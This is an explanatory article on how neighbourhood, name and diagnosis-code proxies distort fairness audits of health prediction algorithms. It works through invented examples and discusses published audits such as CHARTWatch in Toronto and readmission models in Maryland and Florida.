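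Non-binary people are more likely than cisgender people (those whose gender matches their sex at birth) to live in the downtown of a large city, but the difference is too small to make location a useful proxy. About 15.5% of non-binary people lived in these downtowns, compared with 4.7% of cisgender people. An analyst who labelled everyone there as non-binary would miss more than five in six non-binary people, and only 0.45% of the labels would be right. Fredericton's downtown had the highest combined share of transgender and non-binary residents, at just 1.8%.

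The expected number of transgender and non-binary people in a dissemination area with 600 residents aged 15 and over is two. *Random (Un)rounding* (2023) explains that census counts are randomly rounded to a multiple of five, with the nearer multiple more likely. A true count of two would therefore have a 60% chance of appearing as zero and a 40% chance of appearing as five.

According to Statistics Canada's *Filling the gaps*, the agency publishes counts of non-binary people only for larger areas, to protect people's privacy. Elsewhere it uses two categories, "Men+" and "Women+", and divides non-binary people between them. A neighbourhood table with these categories therefore doesn't show how many non-binary people it includes.

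### Sex markers, first names and diagnosis codes

Since neighbourhood data cannot help, analysts rely on other information about the person. Each source misses different people.

The recorded sex marker is accurate enough for comparing men and women, because for most people sex at birth and gender match. It cannot identify transgender people, because a single field cannot show that a person's gender differs from their sex at birth. Non-binary people appear as whichever sex is recorded.

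When a record has no sex marker, a program can infer sex from the person's first name. It looks up how often people with that name are female and assigns the more common sex. It will often be wrong about people whose names are used by both sexes, or whose names are usually male in one country and female in another. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Canada. The program may also misclassify transgender people whose records still contain their birth names, and it has no category for non-binary people.

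Diagnosis codes and hormone prescriptions miss transgender people who have not transitioned medically. They can also wrongly flag people who take the same hormones for other reasons, such as menopause. Because the group is so small, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Among 100,000 patients, about 330 would be transgender or non-binary. A rule that found half of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else would flag 165 people correctly and about 498 incorrectly, a positive predictive value of 25%.

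The reliable alternative is to ask two questions, one about sex at birth and one about gender. CIHI's *In Pursuit of Health Equity* (2018) describes this as international best practice, because comparing the two answers identifies transgender people without relying on their medical history. It recommends asking about lived gender, meaning how a person presents in daily life, but notes that only about half of transgender people live full time in the gender they feel themselves to be, so the question could miss many of the others.

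Even if every patient answered accurately, a hospital with 10,000 patients would have about 33 who were transgender or non-binary. If three of them had an emergency admission in a year and an algorithm flagged two, its true positive rate for this group would be 67%. One more correct prediction would make it 100%. CIHI suggests combining several years of data for small groups. This would provide more cases, but problems would take longer to detect.

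## How proxy errors distort a fairness audit

When a neighbourhood proxy puts people in the wrong group, the gap measured in a fairness audit is often smaller than the true gap, but it can also be larger or even reversed. The result depends on whether the algorithm's errors vary with a person's own circumstances, the place where the person lives, or both, which auditors can rarely tell from health records alone.

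### How a gap shrinks

Suppose the 10,000 people in the earlier income example were all admitted to hospital. As before, 2,000 have low incomes and 2,000 live in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, but only 700 are in both groups. Before they were admitted, an algorithm had flagged 60% of the low-income patients and 80% of the others, wherever they lived. The true positive rate is therefore 20 points lower for low-income patients.

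An analyst who does not know anyone's income compares neighbourhoods instead. Patients with low incomes make up 35% of those from the poorest fifth and 16.25% of those from elsewhere, so the true positive rates are:

- Poorest fifth: 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 80% = 73%
- Other neighbourhoods: 0.1625 × 60% + 0.8375 × 80% = 76.75%

The analyst would find a gap of 3.75 points.

The same calculation works for any pair of rates. If *a* is the true positive rate for people with low incomes and *b* is the rate for everyone else, then

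rate in the poorest fifth = PPV × *a* + (1 − PPV) × *b*

rate elsewhere = (1 − NPV) × *a* + NPV × *b*

where PPV and NPV are the proxy's positive and negative predictive values. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

This is the formula used earlier for the gap in hospital admissions, applied here to an algorithm's errors. The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for random labels. In this example it is 0.35 + 0.8375 − 1 = 0.1875, so the measured gap is less than a fifth of the true one. The predictive values in the colorectal cancer study (36% and 81%) give a similar factor of 0.17.

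The predictive values have to be calculated among people who had the outcome, because a true positive rate covers only those people. This matters when the groups differ in risk, as in the earlier example with admission rates of 20% and 10%. In that example, 140 of the 270 admitted patients from the poorest fifth had low incomes, so the positive predictive value rises to 52%. The negative predictive value falls to 72%, the factor becomes 0.24, and the 20-point gap appears as 4.8 points.

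For a gap in false positive rates, the analyst needs the predictive values among people who did *not* have the outcome.

### How many more patients an audit needs

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of patients needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting a gap shrunk to 0.1875 times its original size takes about 28 times as many patients (1 / 0.1875²).

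A calculation that also allows for the spread of the rates gives a multiple of about 25. For an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 275 hospital patients using their real incomes, or about 6,700 using the neighbourhood label.

An audit that finds no significant gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods is weak evidence that an algorithm treats rich and poor people equally. Finding a gap is more informative because, as long as the algorithm's errors depend only on a person's income, the real gap between rich and poor people is in the same direction and larger.

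### When the gap reverses

The formula fails if the algorithm's errors also depend on the neighbourhood. This is likely when an algorithm uses a deprivation index as an input, as SPARRA does. If living in a poor area raises a person's score, the algorithm will flag more of that area's future patients, rich and poor alike. It will flag fewer of the future patients with low incomes who live elsewhere.

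The table shows invented true positive rates for such an algorithm, using the same 10,000 hospital patients.

| | Poorest fifth of neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods | Everyone in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 75% of 700 | 50% of 1,300 | 59% |
| Not low income | 85% of 1,300 | 80% of 6,700 | 81% |
| All patients | 81.5% | 75.1% | |

The algorithm does worse for people with low incomes in both kinds of neighbourhood, and the overall gap is 22 points. But an analyst who can see only the bottom row would find that it does about 6 points better in the poorest neighbourhoods. The analyst might conclude that the algorithm already favours low-income patients, when it misses half of those who live outside the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, whom the audit counts as better off.

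A neighbourhood audit can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the algorithm finds 60% of future patients in the poorest neighbourhoods and 80% elsewhere, whatever their incomes, perhaps because clinics in poor areas send in fewer records. The audit would show a gap of 20 points. But most people with low incomes live outside the poorest neighbourhoods, so the true positive rate is 73% for people with low incomes and 76.75% for everyone else, a real gap of only 3.75 points.

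### Using probabilities instead of labels

Analysts can use probabilities for income, as they do for race. A patient from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods would count as 35% low-income and 65% not, and a patient from elsewhere as 16.25% low-income. The audit can still get the gap between income groups wrong.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, traced the error in this method to a single source, which is the covariance between group membership and the algorithm's decision among people with the same proxy value. For a group's true positive rate, this works out as

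error in the estimated rate = −(average covariance within neighbourhoods) / (group's share of patients)

If the algorithm flags people with low incomes less often than their better-off neighbours, the covariance is negative and the estimate for people with low incomes is too high. The method gives the right answer if the algorithm is equally likely to flag neighbours whatever their incomes, because the covariance is then zero.

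The next table compares the two methods in the three invented cases. A positive number means the true positive rate is lower for people with low incomes.

| What the algorithm's errors depend on | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 20 points | 3.75 points | 0.7 points |
| Neighbourhood only | 3.75 points | 20 points | 3.75 points |
| Both, as in the reversal | 22 points | −6 points | −1 point |

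Estimating the income gap from neighbourhood probabilities gives the exact answer when only neighbourhood affects the outcome, but misses nearly all of the gap when only income does. In this example, the estimate is 0.1875 × 0.1875, or about 3.5%, of the true gap. The gap shrinks twice because each neighbourhood's rate already averages rich and poor patients together, and the method then averages those rates again to estimate a rate for each income group.

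Another common method labels only people whose estimated probability of belonging to a group is above a threshold, such as 80%, and drops the rest. Chen and colleagues found that this can make a disparity look either too large or too small, and tested their results on mortgage applications, with location as a proxy for race. Kallus and colleagues report that earlier research on mortgages found that estimated race tends to exaggerate disparities, and that the results are very sensitive to the threshold.

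The threshold changes which members of a group the analyst studies. When the analyst infers race from location alone, an 80% probability threshold includes only those Black patients who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If an algorithm misses many patients there, whatever their race, the audit will overstate the racial gap because it excludes Black patients in mixed areas. If the algorithm works worst for Black patients in mostly white areas, the audit will exclude the patients most affected.

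### Why census data usually give only a range

An analyst may have a hospital file that shows each patient's neighbourhood and whether the algorithm flagged the patient, and a census file that shows how common low incomes are in each neighbourhood. Neither file shows both a patient's income and the algorithm's decision.

Kallus and colleagues proved that two such files generally cannot determine the gap, even with unlimited data, because many different gaps would produce exactly the same files. They can only set limits on it. The limits come from simple counting, as the first example shows, where the algorithm's errors depended only on income:

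| | Poorest fifth of neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,460 | 6,140 |
| Patients missed | 540 | 1,860 |
| Patients with low incomes | 700 | 1,300 |
| Fewest low-income patients the algorithm could have flagged | 160 | 0 |
| Most low-income patients the algorithm could have flagged | 700 | 1,300 |

In the poorest fifth, 700 patients had low incomes and the algorithm missed 540 patients in total, so it must have flagged at least 160 low-income patients. Elsewhere, it missed 1,860 patients, who could include all 1,300 with low incomes.

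The algorithm could therefore have flagged anywhere from 160 (8%) to all of the 2,000 low-income patients. It must have flagged 93% of everyone else in the first case and 70% in the second. The gap could be anything from 85 points against people with low incomes to 30 points in their favour. This range includes both the true gap of 20 points and no gap.

This range assumes that the analyst knows the share of low-income people among the *patients* from each neighbourhood, but a census gives only the share among all residents. For a true positive rate, this extra uncertainty usually makes the range even wider.

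A stronger proxy narrows the range. If 1,900 of the 2,000 low-income patients lived in the poorest fifth, the same calculation would give a gap of between 12.5 and 25 points against low-income patients. The analyst could then be sure that a gap existed, though not of its exact size.

Kallus and colleagues found that location and income gave wide ranges for racial disparities in mortgage lending, and that mild assumptions narrowed the range for income only slightly. But in a study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow. They argue that a wide range is still useful as a warning against conclusions the data cannot support.

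The range shrinks to a single number if the analyst assumes that group membership makes no difference to the algorithm's results once the proxy is known. The probability method relies on the same assumption. Kallus and colleagues consider it too unrealistic for most purposes, since a surname and an address are unlikely to capture every link between race and the outcome.

### Correcting the gap with known error rates

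Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, are more optimistic about proxies, but they agree that an uncorrected one can mislead. In one test, they used surnames to predict the race of people in COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants. Some models had a disparity of 2 points out of a possible 100 by predicted race, but more than 10 by actual race. One type of model also looked fairer than another by predicted race when it was actually less fair, so a developer could have chosen the wrong one.

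However, they point out that an analyst who knows how often the proxy is wrong can reverse the damage. If the algorithm's errors depend only on the true group, the correction is the shrinkage formula turned around:

true gap = measured gap / (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the first example, dividing 3.75 by 0.1875 recovers the true gap of 20 points. A linked sample of patients whose incomes are known could supply the predictive values.

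The correction magnifies the margin of error along with the gap. If the measured gap is 3.75 points with a margin of error of 2 points, the corrected gap is 20 points with a margin of about 11. A small mistake in the predictive values also changes the result. An analyst who used a factor of 0.25, perhaps from a study of another city, instead of 0.1875 would get a corrected gap of 15 points rather than 20.

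Using the formula when place also matters can be worse than making no correction. In the reversal example, the measured gap was about 6.4 points in favour of the poorest neighbourhoods. Dividing by 0.1875 would turn this into a 34-point advantage for people with low incomes, who are actually at a 22-point disadvantage.

A fuller version from Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by using separate error rates for people the algorithm flagged and people it did not. In the reversal example, the neighbourhood label is correct for 45% of the low-income patients whom the algorithm flagged but only 21% of those it missed. An analyst who knew these two figures, and the matching figures for everyone else, could calculate the true gap exactly. But these figures would have to come from patients whose incomes and predictions are both known, and an analyst with that data could already audit the algorithm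 directly, though perhaps on a small sample.

The researchers also propose a way to estimate the error rates without knowing anyone's true group. It needs three informative proxies and uses how often they agree. If all three are usually right and their mistakes are unrelated, only certain error rates could produce the observed pattern of agreement.

Proxies drawn from neighbourhood data tend to make the same mistakes. If an analyst used area income, area education and a deprivation index, all three would be wrong about a poor widow in a rich neighbourhood. Because they would agree with one another, they would seem more accurate than they are. For some attributes, the errors would be less closely related if the analyst combined different kinds of sources, such as an address, a surname and the type of insurance.

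Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies partly for privacy, because a proxy that is often wrong reveals less about each person. Their method worked in the COMPAS data with proxies that were only about 69% accurate. But weaker proxies make the final estimate less precise, which is a serious problem for rare health outcomes.

### Which assumptions fit health data

The shrinkage formula assumes that a person's neighbourhood makes no difference once income is known, while the probability method assumes that income makes no difference once the neighbourhood is known. These assumptions cannot both hold for the same algorithm unless the gap is zero or the proxy is perfect.

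The assumption behind the shrinkage formula is most plausible when an algorithm uses only clinical information and everyone attends the same hospital. Such an algorithm may miss poor patients whose records are thin because they could not afford time off work for appointments, but this would happen in rich areas as well as poor ones. The assumption is least plausible when the algorithm uses a neighbourhood score as an input, or when hospitals and clinics keep records of different quality.

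The assumption behind the probability method fits problems that affect everyone in an area equally, such as a clinic that does not share its data. It fits prescription costs poorly, because they are a bigger barrier for low-income patients than for their better-off neighbours.

Real algorithms probably depend on both. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared errors for Black and White patients in different hospitals. The racial gaps were generally smaller in hospitals with a larger share of Black patients. In Florida hospitals where more than half the patients were Black, the gap reversed for two of the models. So a patient's race alone did not determine how well a model worked.

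Both methods also need figures that describe the patients in the audit. A census describes residents, but people who go into hospital are often older and poorer than their neighbours. In the example with unequal risks, 35% of residents in the poorest fifth had low incomes, compared with 52% of those who went into hospital. An analyst who used the census share would underestimate the proportion of patients with low incomes, even if every other assumption held.

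### A patient-deterioration model in Toronto

Some audits of health algorithms use neighbourhood groups, but most health algorithms are not audited at all. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that only 8 fully addressed whether their models worked equally well for different groups, while 105 did not address it at all.

CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is one of the few health algorithms in daily use that have a published audit. It warns staff when a patient on the general medicine wards is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. It uses more than 100 items from the patient's record, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024).

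A 2025 evaluation compared an algorithm's errors by age, sex and homelessness, using data about individual patients. Data on race were missing or unreliable, so the researchers used a neighbourhood measure of material resources as a stand-in for income, and a measure of the neighbourhood's share of racialized people and newcomers as a stand-in for race. True positive rates were broadly similar in every comparison. False alarms were more common among the oldest patients but did not differ meaningfully between neighbourhoods.

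The neighbourhood results are reassuring about neighbourhoods themselves, but they provide little evidence about race or income. In the income example, an audit needed about 6,700 patients with the outcome to detect a 20-point gap. These wards admit only about 4,000 patients a year, few of whom die or need intensive care. Unity Health Toronto reports that 1.6% of patients died without having been in palliative care while the algorithm was in use, compared with 2.1% before. The evaluation had too few events to study combinations of groups, such as older women in poor areas.

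Even an audit that uses recorded race can leave a large gap uncertain when there are few events. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts when children in intensive care will get critically worse. The model caught 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07), and the paper concluded that the model was fair across demographic groups. But the uncertainty range for Black patients was 33% to 81%, so the data fit both a very large gap and almost none. With a proxy as weak as the one in the income example, the 26-point difference would have looked like 5 points.

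The Toronto evaluation also shows the value of identifying a group directly. After the algorithm came into use, the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share among other patients did not change significantly. These figures measure care after an alert, not the algorithm's accuracy. Even so, a comparison of neighbourhoods would probably have missed the change, because homeless patients often have no neighbourhood to look up.

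### Child hospitalization in Cincinnati

In *Precision risk assessment for pediatric hospitalization using address-level data in Cincinnati, Ohio*, Hartlage, Duan and colleagues (2026) scored all 77,077 residential addresses in the city for the risk that a child living there would be hospitalized. The scores used 30 inputs, including housing violations, nearby crime, property values and census-tract figures. Because an apartment building with many children will have more admissions than a house, they also built a version that subtracts the number of births at each address from the number of admissions.

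The audit sorted addresses into four groups by the share of white residents in each address's census block. The largest difference was in the version adjusted for births. In identifying the 2.4% of addresses with the highest risk, its true positive rate differed by 14 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of white residents. Performance was generally worse in the group with the lowest share.

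Hartlage and colleagues note that fairness researchers sometimes use a limit of 20 points, borrowed from US employment law, but they call the 14-point difference "still concerning". They are right to take it seriously, because a city could use the scores to choose homes for inspection, and the audit suggests that it would overlook more high-risk addresses in less white areas. Comparing places is appropriate for that purpose.

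The audit counts addresses, so a house with one child has the same weight as a large apartment building. A block's racial make-up also doesn't identify which children live at an address or which of them went into hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not reflect individual families or children. The audit therefore does not show that the true positive rate is 14 points lower for Black children than for white children.

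The difference between children of different races could be smaller than 14 points if the cause is housing. Single-family homes made up 78% of addresses in the group with the highest share of white residents and 61% in the group with the lowest. Property records have little detail about individual apartments, so the model may do worse for any child who lives in one, whatever the child's race. Records of housing violations are another possible cause, because the city records violations only after a complaint, and people may complain more in some neighbourhoods than in others. If the model also does worse for Black children than for their white neighbours, the difference could be larger than 14 points.

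The comparison also covers the same years of admissions that the researchers used to build the model. When they tested the unadjusted version on the following year, its AUC for finding addresses with at least one admission fell from 0.98 to 0.75. They lacked the birth records to test the adjusted version this way, so nobody knows whether the 14-point difference would hold for future patients.

### Readmission models in Maryland and Florida

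*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared Black and White patients using recorded race, but it defined "low-income" patients as those from ZIP codes in the lowest quarter of the state by median household income. Its income comparison is therefore between patients from richer and poorer ZIP codes, whatever their own incomes.

Two of the models, LACE and HOSPITAL, are scoring systems that hospital staff can use. Another comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs US public health insurance, and the researchers tested it as published and after retraining. The table shows how many percentage points higher the true positive rate was for Black patients than for White patients, and for patients from low-income ZIP codes than for other patients.

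| Model | Maryland, by race | Maryland, by ZIP code income | Florida, by race | Florida, by ZIP code income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 10 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| HOSPITAL | 7 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| CMS, as published | 10 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| CMS, retrained | 5 | 3 | 13 | 5 |

Two of the Maryland gaps, by race for LACE and by income for the retrained CMS model, were not statistically significant. False positive rates were also 2 to 13 points higher for Black patients and 2 to 6 points higher for patients from low-income ZIP codes.

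The gaps are larger by race than by income for every model in both states, but race and income were measured differently, so this doesn't show that race matters more to how the models perform. Patients' racial groups come from their records, while their income groups are inferred from ZIP codes, which put many patients in the wrong group and may have shrunk the income gap. The income gap could also be partly a racial gap, if Black patients are more likely to live in low-income ZIP codes.

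This audit covered millions of hospital stays, so it could detect small differences. It is good evidence that the models flag more patients from poor areas, both correctly and incorrectly. But its size does not help show how the models treat patients with low incomes, because a larger sample reduces chance error without correcting wrong income labels.

The researchers also warn that error rates can be misleading. A readmission appears in the data only if the patient returns to hospital. If a patient needed to go back but could not get there, the model's warning counts as a false positive. A higher false positive rate in poor areas could therefore reflect gaps in care as well as errors in the model.

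### How other audits describe the problem

Several other audits, including the Minnesota dementia study, define groups by area. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays at a California health system. The model's developers compared predicted and actual numbers by race, gender and two neighbourhood indices. They had each patient's race and gender, so they needed the indices only to measure social vulnerability.

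Researchers often acknowledge that neighbourhood indices may misrepresent individual patients. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time*, an audit of a model that predicts deaths, averaged the Area Deprivation Index over whole ZIP codes. It notes that the index may not match a patient's own socioeconomic status, and that the ZIP code average may not even match the index for the patient's block.

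Papers that discuss how proxy errors affect their results may mention only that the errors can make gaps look smaller. *California Healthy Places Index and COVID-19 hospitalization risk*, a study of patients rather than an audit, warns that using ZIP codes may have weakened the associations it found. It is reasonable to expect this weakening for many health gaps. But when an algorithm uses the neighbourhood as an input, the same warning could mislead readers into thinking that the true gap must be larger and in the same direction.

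## Neighbourhood measures in training and in fairness corrections

A neighbourhood figure that is too weak for an audit may still be useful as an input to a model. How much it helps depends on why people in poor areas are sicker. If the cause is the place itself, such as polluted air or a shortage of doctors, the figure can improve predictions for everyone who lives there. If people there are sicker only because more residents have low incomes, a model that relies on the figure will underestimate the risk of poor people who live elsewhere.

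### A model that uses only the area

Suppose that in the earlier population of 10,000, people with low incomes have a 10% chance of going into hospital within a year and everyone else has a 4% chance, wherever they live. An analyst who does not know anyone's income trains a model on neighbourhoods alone. The best it can do is predict the average for each kind of neighbourhood:

poorest fifth = 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 4% = 6.1%

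elsewhere = 0.1625 × 10% + 0.8375 × 4% = 5.0%

| | People | Real risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, poorest fifth of neighbourhoods | 700 | 10% | 6.1% |
| Low income, elsewhere | 1,300 | 10% | 5.0% |
| Not low income, poorest fifth of neighbourhoods | 1,300 | 4% | 6.1% |
| Not low income, elsewhere | 6,700 | 4% | 5.0% |

The model is calibrated by area. It correctly predicts 122 admissions from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and 398 from the rest. But it predicts only half the true risk for the 1,300 people with low incomes who live outside the poorest fifth, and a calibration check by neighbourhood would not reveal this.

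If a clinic used these scores to choose 2,000 people to phone, it would phone everyone in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, reaching 700 of the 2,000 people with low incomes. The calls would reach 122 of the 520 people who later go into hospital, compared with 104 if the clinic had picked names at random and 200 if it had known everyone's income.

Real models draw on more information. The California model in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, which helps staff choose patients for care management, uses health records and insurance claims. Past diagnoses and hospital stays identify some high-risk patients wherever they live, so neighbourhood data adds less to the prediction. These records are least helpful for patients who rarely see a doctor, because those patients have few recorded diagnoses.

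If a person's risk depended only on the neighbourhood, the same two predictions would be right for everyone. The analyst's data would be the same in both cases, with admission rates of 6.1% and 5.0%, so the analyst would need outside evidence to tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Evidence that place affects health

The strongest evidence on neighbourhoods and health comes from randomised experiments. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) cites a US housing experiment in which a lottery decided which families got help to move out of poor neighbourhoods. Physical health improved among the families who got help. Because they were chosen by chance, differences in earlier income are unlikely to explain the improvement. The experiment shows that place can affect health, but not how well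 a deprivation index captures the effect.

*Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of area and personal measures. The researchers linked the primary care records of more than 2.8 million US patients to their answers to a Census Bureau survey. They then tested how strongly eight area measures and three personal ones (education, household poverty and occupation) were related to high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and death.

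Area measures were generally more strongly related to the three illnesses than personal measures. The reverse was true for deaths, with education and household poverty ahead of every area measure. The area and personal measures were only weakly correlated (0.11 to 0.33).

The results for illness are hard to explain if an area measure is only a poor guide to personal circumstances. In the invented population, where only income matters, the odds of going into hospital are 2.7 times as high for people with low incomes as for everyone else, but only 1.2 times as high in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods as elsewhere. An area measure can do better than a personal one only if it contains something the personal one lacks.

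That could be an effect of the place or of something else about the people. A deprivation index combines many figures, while each personal measure in the study covers one aspect of a person's life. Someone's neighbourhood may reflect savings or past earnings that a question about education misses. Limburg and colleagues also tested each measure in a separate model, so their results do not show whether area still matters among people with the same income and education.

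The personal measures may have been at a disadvantage because of when they were collected. People answered the survey between 2005 and 2022, so some answers were more than a decade older than the health records from 2019 to 2021. The result for deaths may have differed because of access to care. An illness appears in the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, and people with low incomes may have more undiagnosed illness, but a death is recorded whether or not the person had seen a doctor.

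The study is also relevant to the dispute over how to calculate the Area Deprivation Index. The original version, which standardises its figures, was the most consistent of the eight measures. The version on the Neighborhood Atlas website, which does not standardise them, did not predict high blood pressure in small towns and rural areas. Area and personal measures were both generally weaker outside large cities.

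All these results compare groups. They show that illness is more common in deprived areas, but they don't show that an area is a good guide to which residents are ill. Group averages are enough for some purposes, such as payments that have to match the average need of a provider's patients. Maryland and the federal agency that runs Medicare have used area measures to direct extra money to providers whose patients live in more deprived areas, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data*, a summary by two of the researchers. According to the summary, the study found associations but did not establish that deprivation causes illness.

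### Heart and kidney risk scores

Some widely used clinical algorithms already include neighbourhood deprivation. QRISK3, which doctors in the UK use to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, uses the Townsend score for the patient's postcode. The score combines unemployment, overcrowding, the share of households without a car and the share that do not own their home. In the United States, the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which also estimate heart risk, do not require neighbourhood data, but a doctor can add the patient's ZIP code to include the Social Deprivation Index.

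An area score can therefore change a patient's treatment. If two patients have the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol, the one in the more deprived postcode gets the higher risk estimate, and may be offered medication when the other is not. The difference is reasonable if living in a deprived area raises the risk, or if residents tend to have other risks that the algorithm does not measure. But a poor patient in a rich postcode gets the lower estimate, as in the invented example.

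To decide whether an index belongs in a model, Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues recommend in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms* that developers first draw a diagram of how social conditions could lead to the outcome, and then choose an index that covers the parts missing from the patient's record. Their example is an equation that predicts kidney failure from age, sex and two laboratory tests. Access to care, healthy food and safe places to exercise could all affect how fast kidney disease gets worse, but the equation includes none of them.

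An index could also help a model work in new places. A model trained without social inputs in one region may misjudge risk in regions where patients are much more deprived. But a model cannot learn much about deprivation from a region where everyone is similarly well off. In that case, Foryciarz and colleagues suggest using the index to compare the training population with the new one and decide whether the model needs more testing.

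Kidney disease can develop over decades, so the neighbourhood where a patient lived at 40 may have contributed more to it than the one where the patient lives at 70. The current neighbourhood may matter more for how quickly an existing disease progresses, because it affects access to treatment.

### Little gain in intensive care

Adding area data does not always improve a model. In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) took 42,665 adult intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. They added hundreds of facts about the places where the patients lived, such as income, education and public transport, and trained models to predict death in hospital, death within a year and readmission within 30 days.

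The area data did not improve overall accuracy. On their own, they predicted outcomes only slightly better than chance, with an AUC below 0.60. For readmission, a model using test results, existing illnesses and basic demographics had an AUC of 0.67 with or without the area data. The area data also brought no improvement in a second dataset of 13,324 patients from across the United States.

Some other measures did change when the researchers added county data to a model that used all the hospital records. For deaths in hospital, the model's average calibration error fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and its false positive rate fell from 9% to 4%, but the model identified a smaller share of the patients who died.

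Yang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that area data can make models fairer for some vulnerable groups. They tested five groups of patients with diabetes, including Black patients and patients over 75, using nine combinations of inputs, three measures of performance and three outcomes. Of the resulting 405 comparisons, 19 showed a significant improvement and 14 a significant loss. At the study's 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. Patients over 75 had the best results, with five improvements and one loss, while Black patients had seven of each.

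The study is also a hard test for area data. A critically ill patient's current blood tests probably predict survival better than their neighbourhood does. Some of the data described whole counties, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the rest described counties or census tracts. Data on smaller areas might have worked better, especially for predicting illness years ahead in people who are still healthy.

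### Measuring conditions directly

Tang and colleagues argue that fairness research should pay more attention to places and institutions, rather than only to characteristics such as race and sex. They use the term "social determinant" for a condition that people share by living in the same place or depending on the same institution, such as air quality or school funding. A government can improve these conditions, and a ZIP code only shows where to look for them.

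About 54,000 breast-screening records from a US health system illustrate the argument. White women in the most deprived quarter of areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in the least deprived quarter. The health system used the same screening guideline everywhere. An audit by race and sex would have put all these women in one group and missed the difference.

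The researchers then simulated what would happen if women in deprived areas had their first screening at the same ages as women in better-off areas. Out of 10,000 screenings, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461. Tang and colleagues say the simulation leaves out much of how cancer develops and does not show what causes the delay.

Tang and colleagues dispute the objection that a social determinant is just another sensitive attribute that existing fairness methods can handle. They argue that those methods try to make a model's results equal across groups, whereas social conditions are measured to find out what puts people at a disadvantage. They also warn that a correction based only on race can overlook people of other races who face the same local problems. For example, if a clinic reserved outreach places for Black patients, their White neighbours who also lived far from a doctor would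 not benefit.

The argument is persuasive for conditions that someone has measured, such as the distance to the nearest screening centre. It is less persuasive for the deprivation index used to sort the women. The index largely summarises the residents' own incomes, education and housing, so women in deprived areas may have been screened later because they could not take time off work, rather than because of anything about the area. A health system would need to know which reason applies, because a new clinic would help women who live far from a screening centre but not those who cannot take time off work.

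### How an address can reveal race

Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence if another input is related to race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) gives insurance status and patterns of illness as examples of inputs that can be proxies for race. Neighbourhood measures can also be proxies, partly because past US housing policy pushed Black families into particular neighbourhoods.

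The two invented cities from the earlier example show how much segregation matters. In both, one racial group makes up 10% of the population. Suppose a model ignores race but adds 2 percentage points to the predicted risk of everyone in the 20% of neighbourhoods where the group's share is highest, because those neighbourhoods are also deprived.

| | Mixed city | Segregated city |
|---|---|---|
| Group members who live in these neighbourhoods | 50% | 90% |
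| Other people who live in these neighbourhoods | 17% | 12% |
| Average points added for group members | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average points added for other people | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the segregated city, the model raises the group's average predicted risk by about 1.6 points more than everyone else's, even though race is not an input.

Foryciarz and colleagues found a correlation of 81% across US census tracts between the Social Deprivation Index and an index that compares the number of affluent White residents with the number of low-income residents who are not White. The Social Deprivation Index has no racial component, but both indices include income, which explains some of the correlation, so the relationship with race alone is probably weaker. Yang and colleagues found that many of their area measures were only weakly related to whether a patient was Black.

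A neighbourhood statistic does not reveal each patient's race. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested whether detailed health records reveal it, using data on about 5.2 million US patients. They added more than 1,000 facts about patients' health and insurance to a model that already used names and addresses to estimate race. The extra data improved the estimates very little, and many errors remained. This result is reassuring about the health data, but it does not show that addresses are harmless, because the model already used them.

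Whether the influence of race is harmful depends on the outcome the model predicts. If residents of a deprived area are sicker, a higher score could bring them more care. But where clinics are scarce, a model that predicts the cost of care, like the algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues examined, could give the area a lower score and direct help away from it.

### Why a correction can miss its target

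A developer who finds a gap between groups can try to correct it, for example by flagging more patients from the group the model serves badly. If the real groups are unknown, the developer has to use proxy groups. *Proxy Fairness (2018)* proposed this because improvements for the proxy groups might carry over to the real ones. Often only a small part of the improvement carries over.

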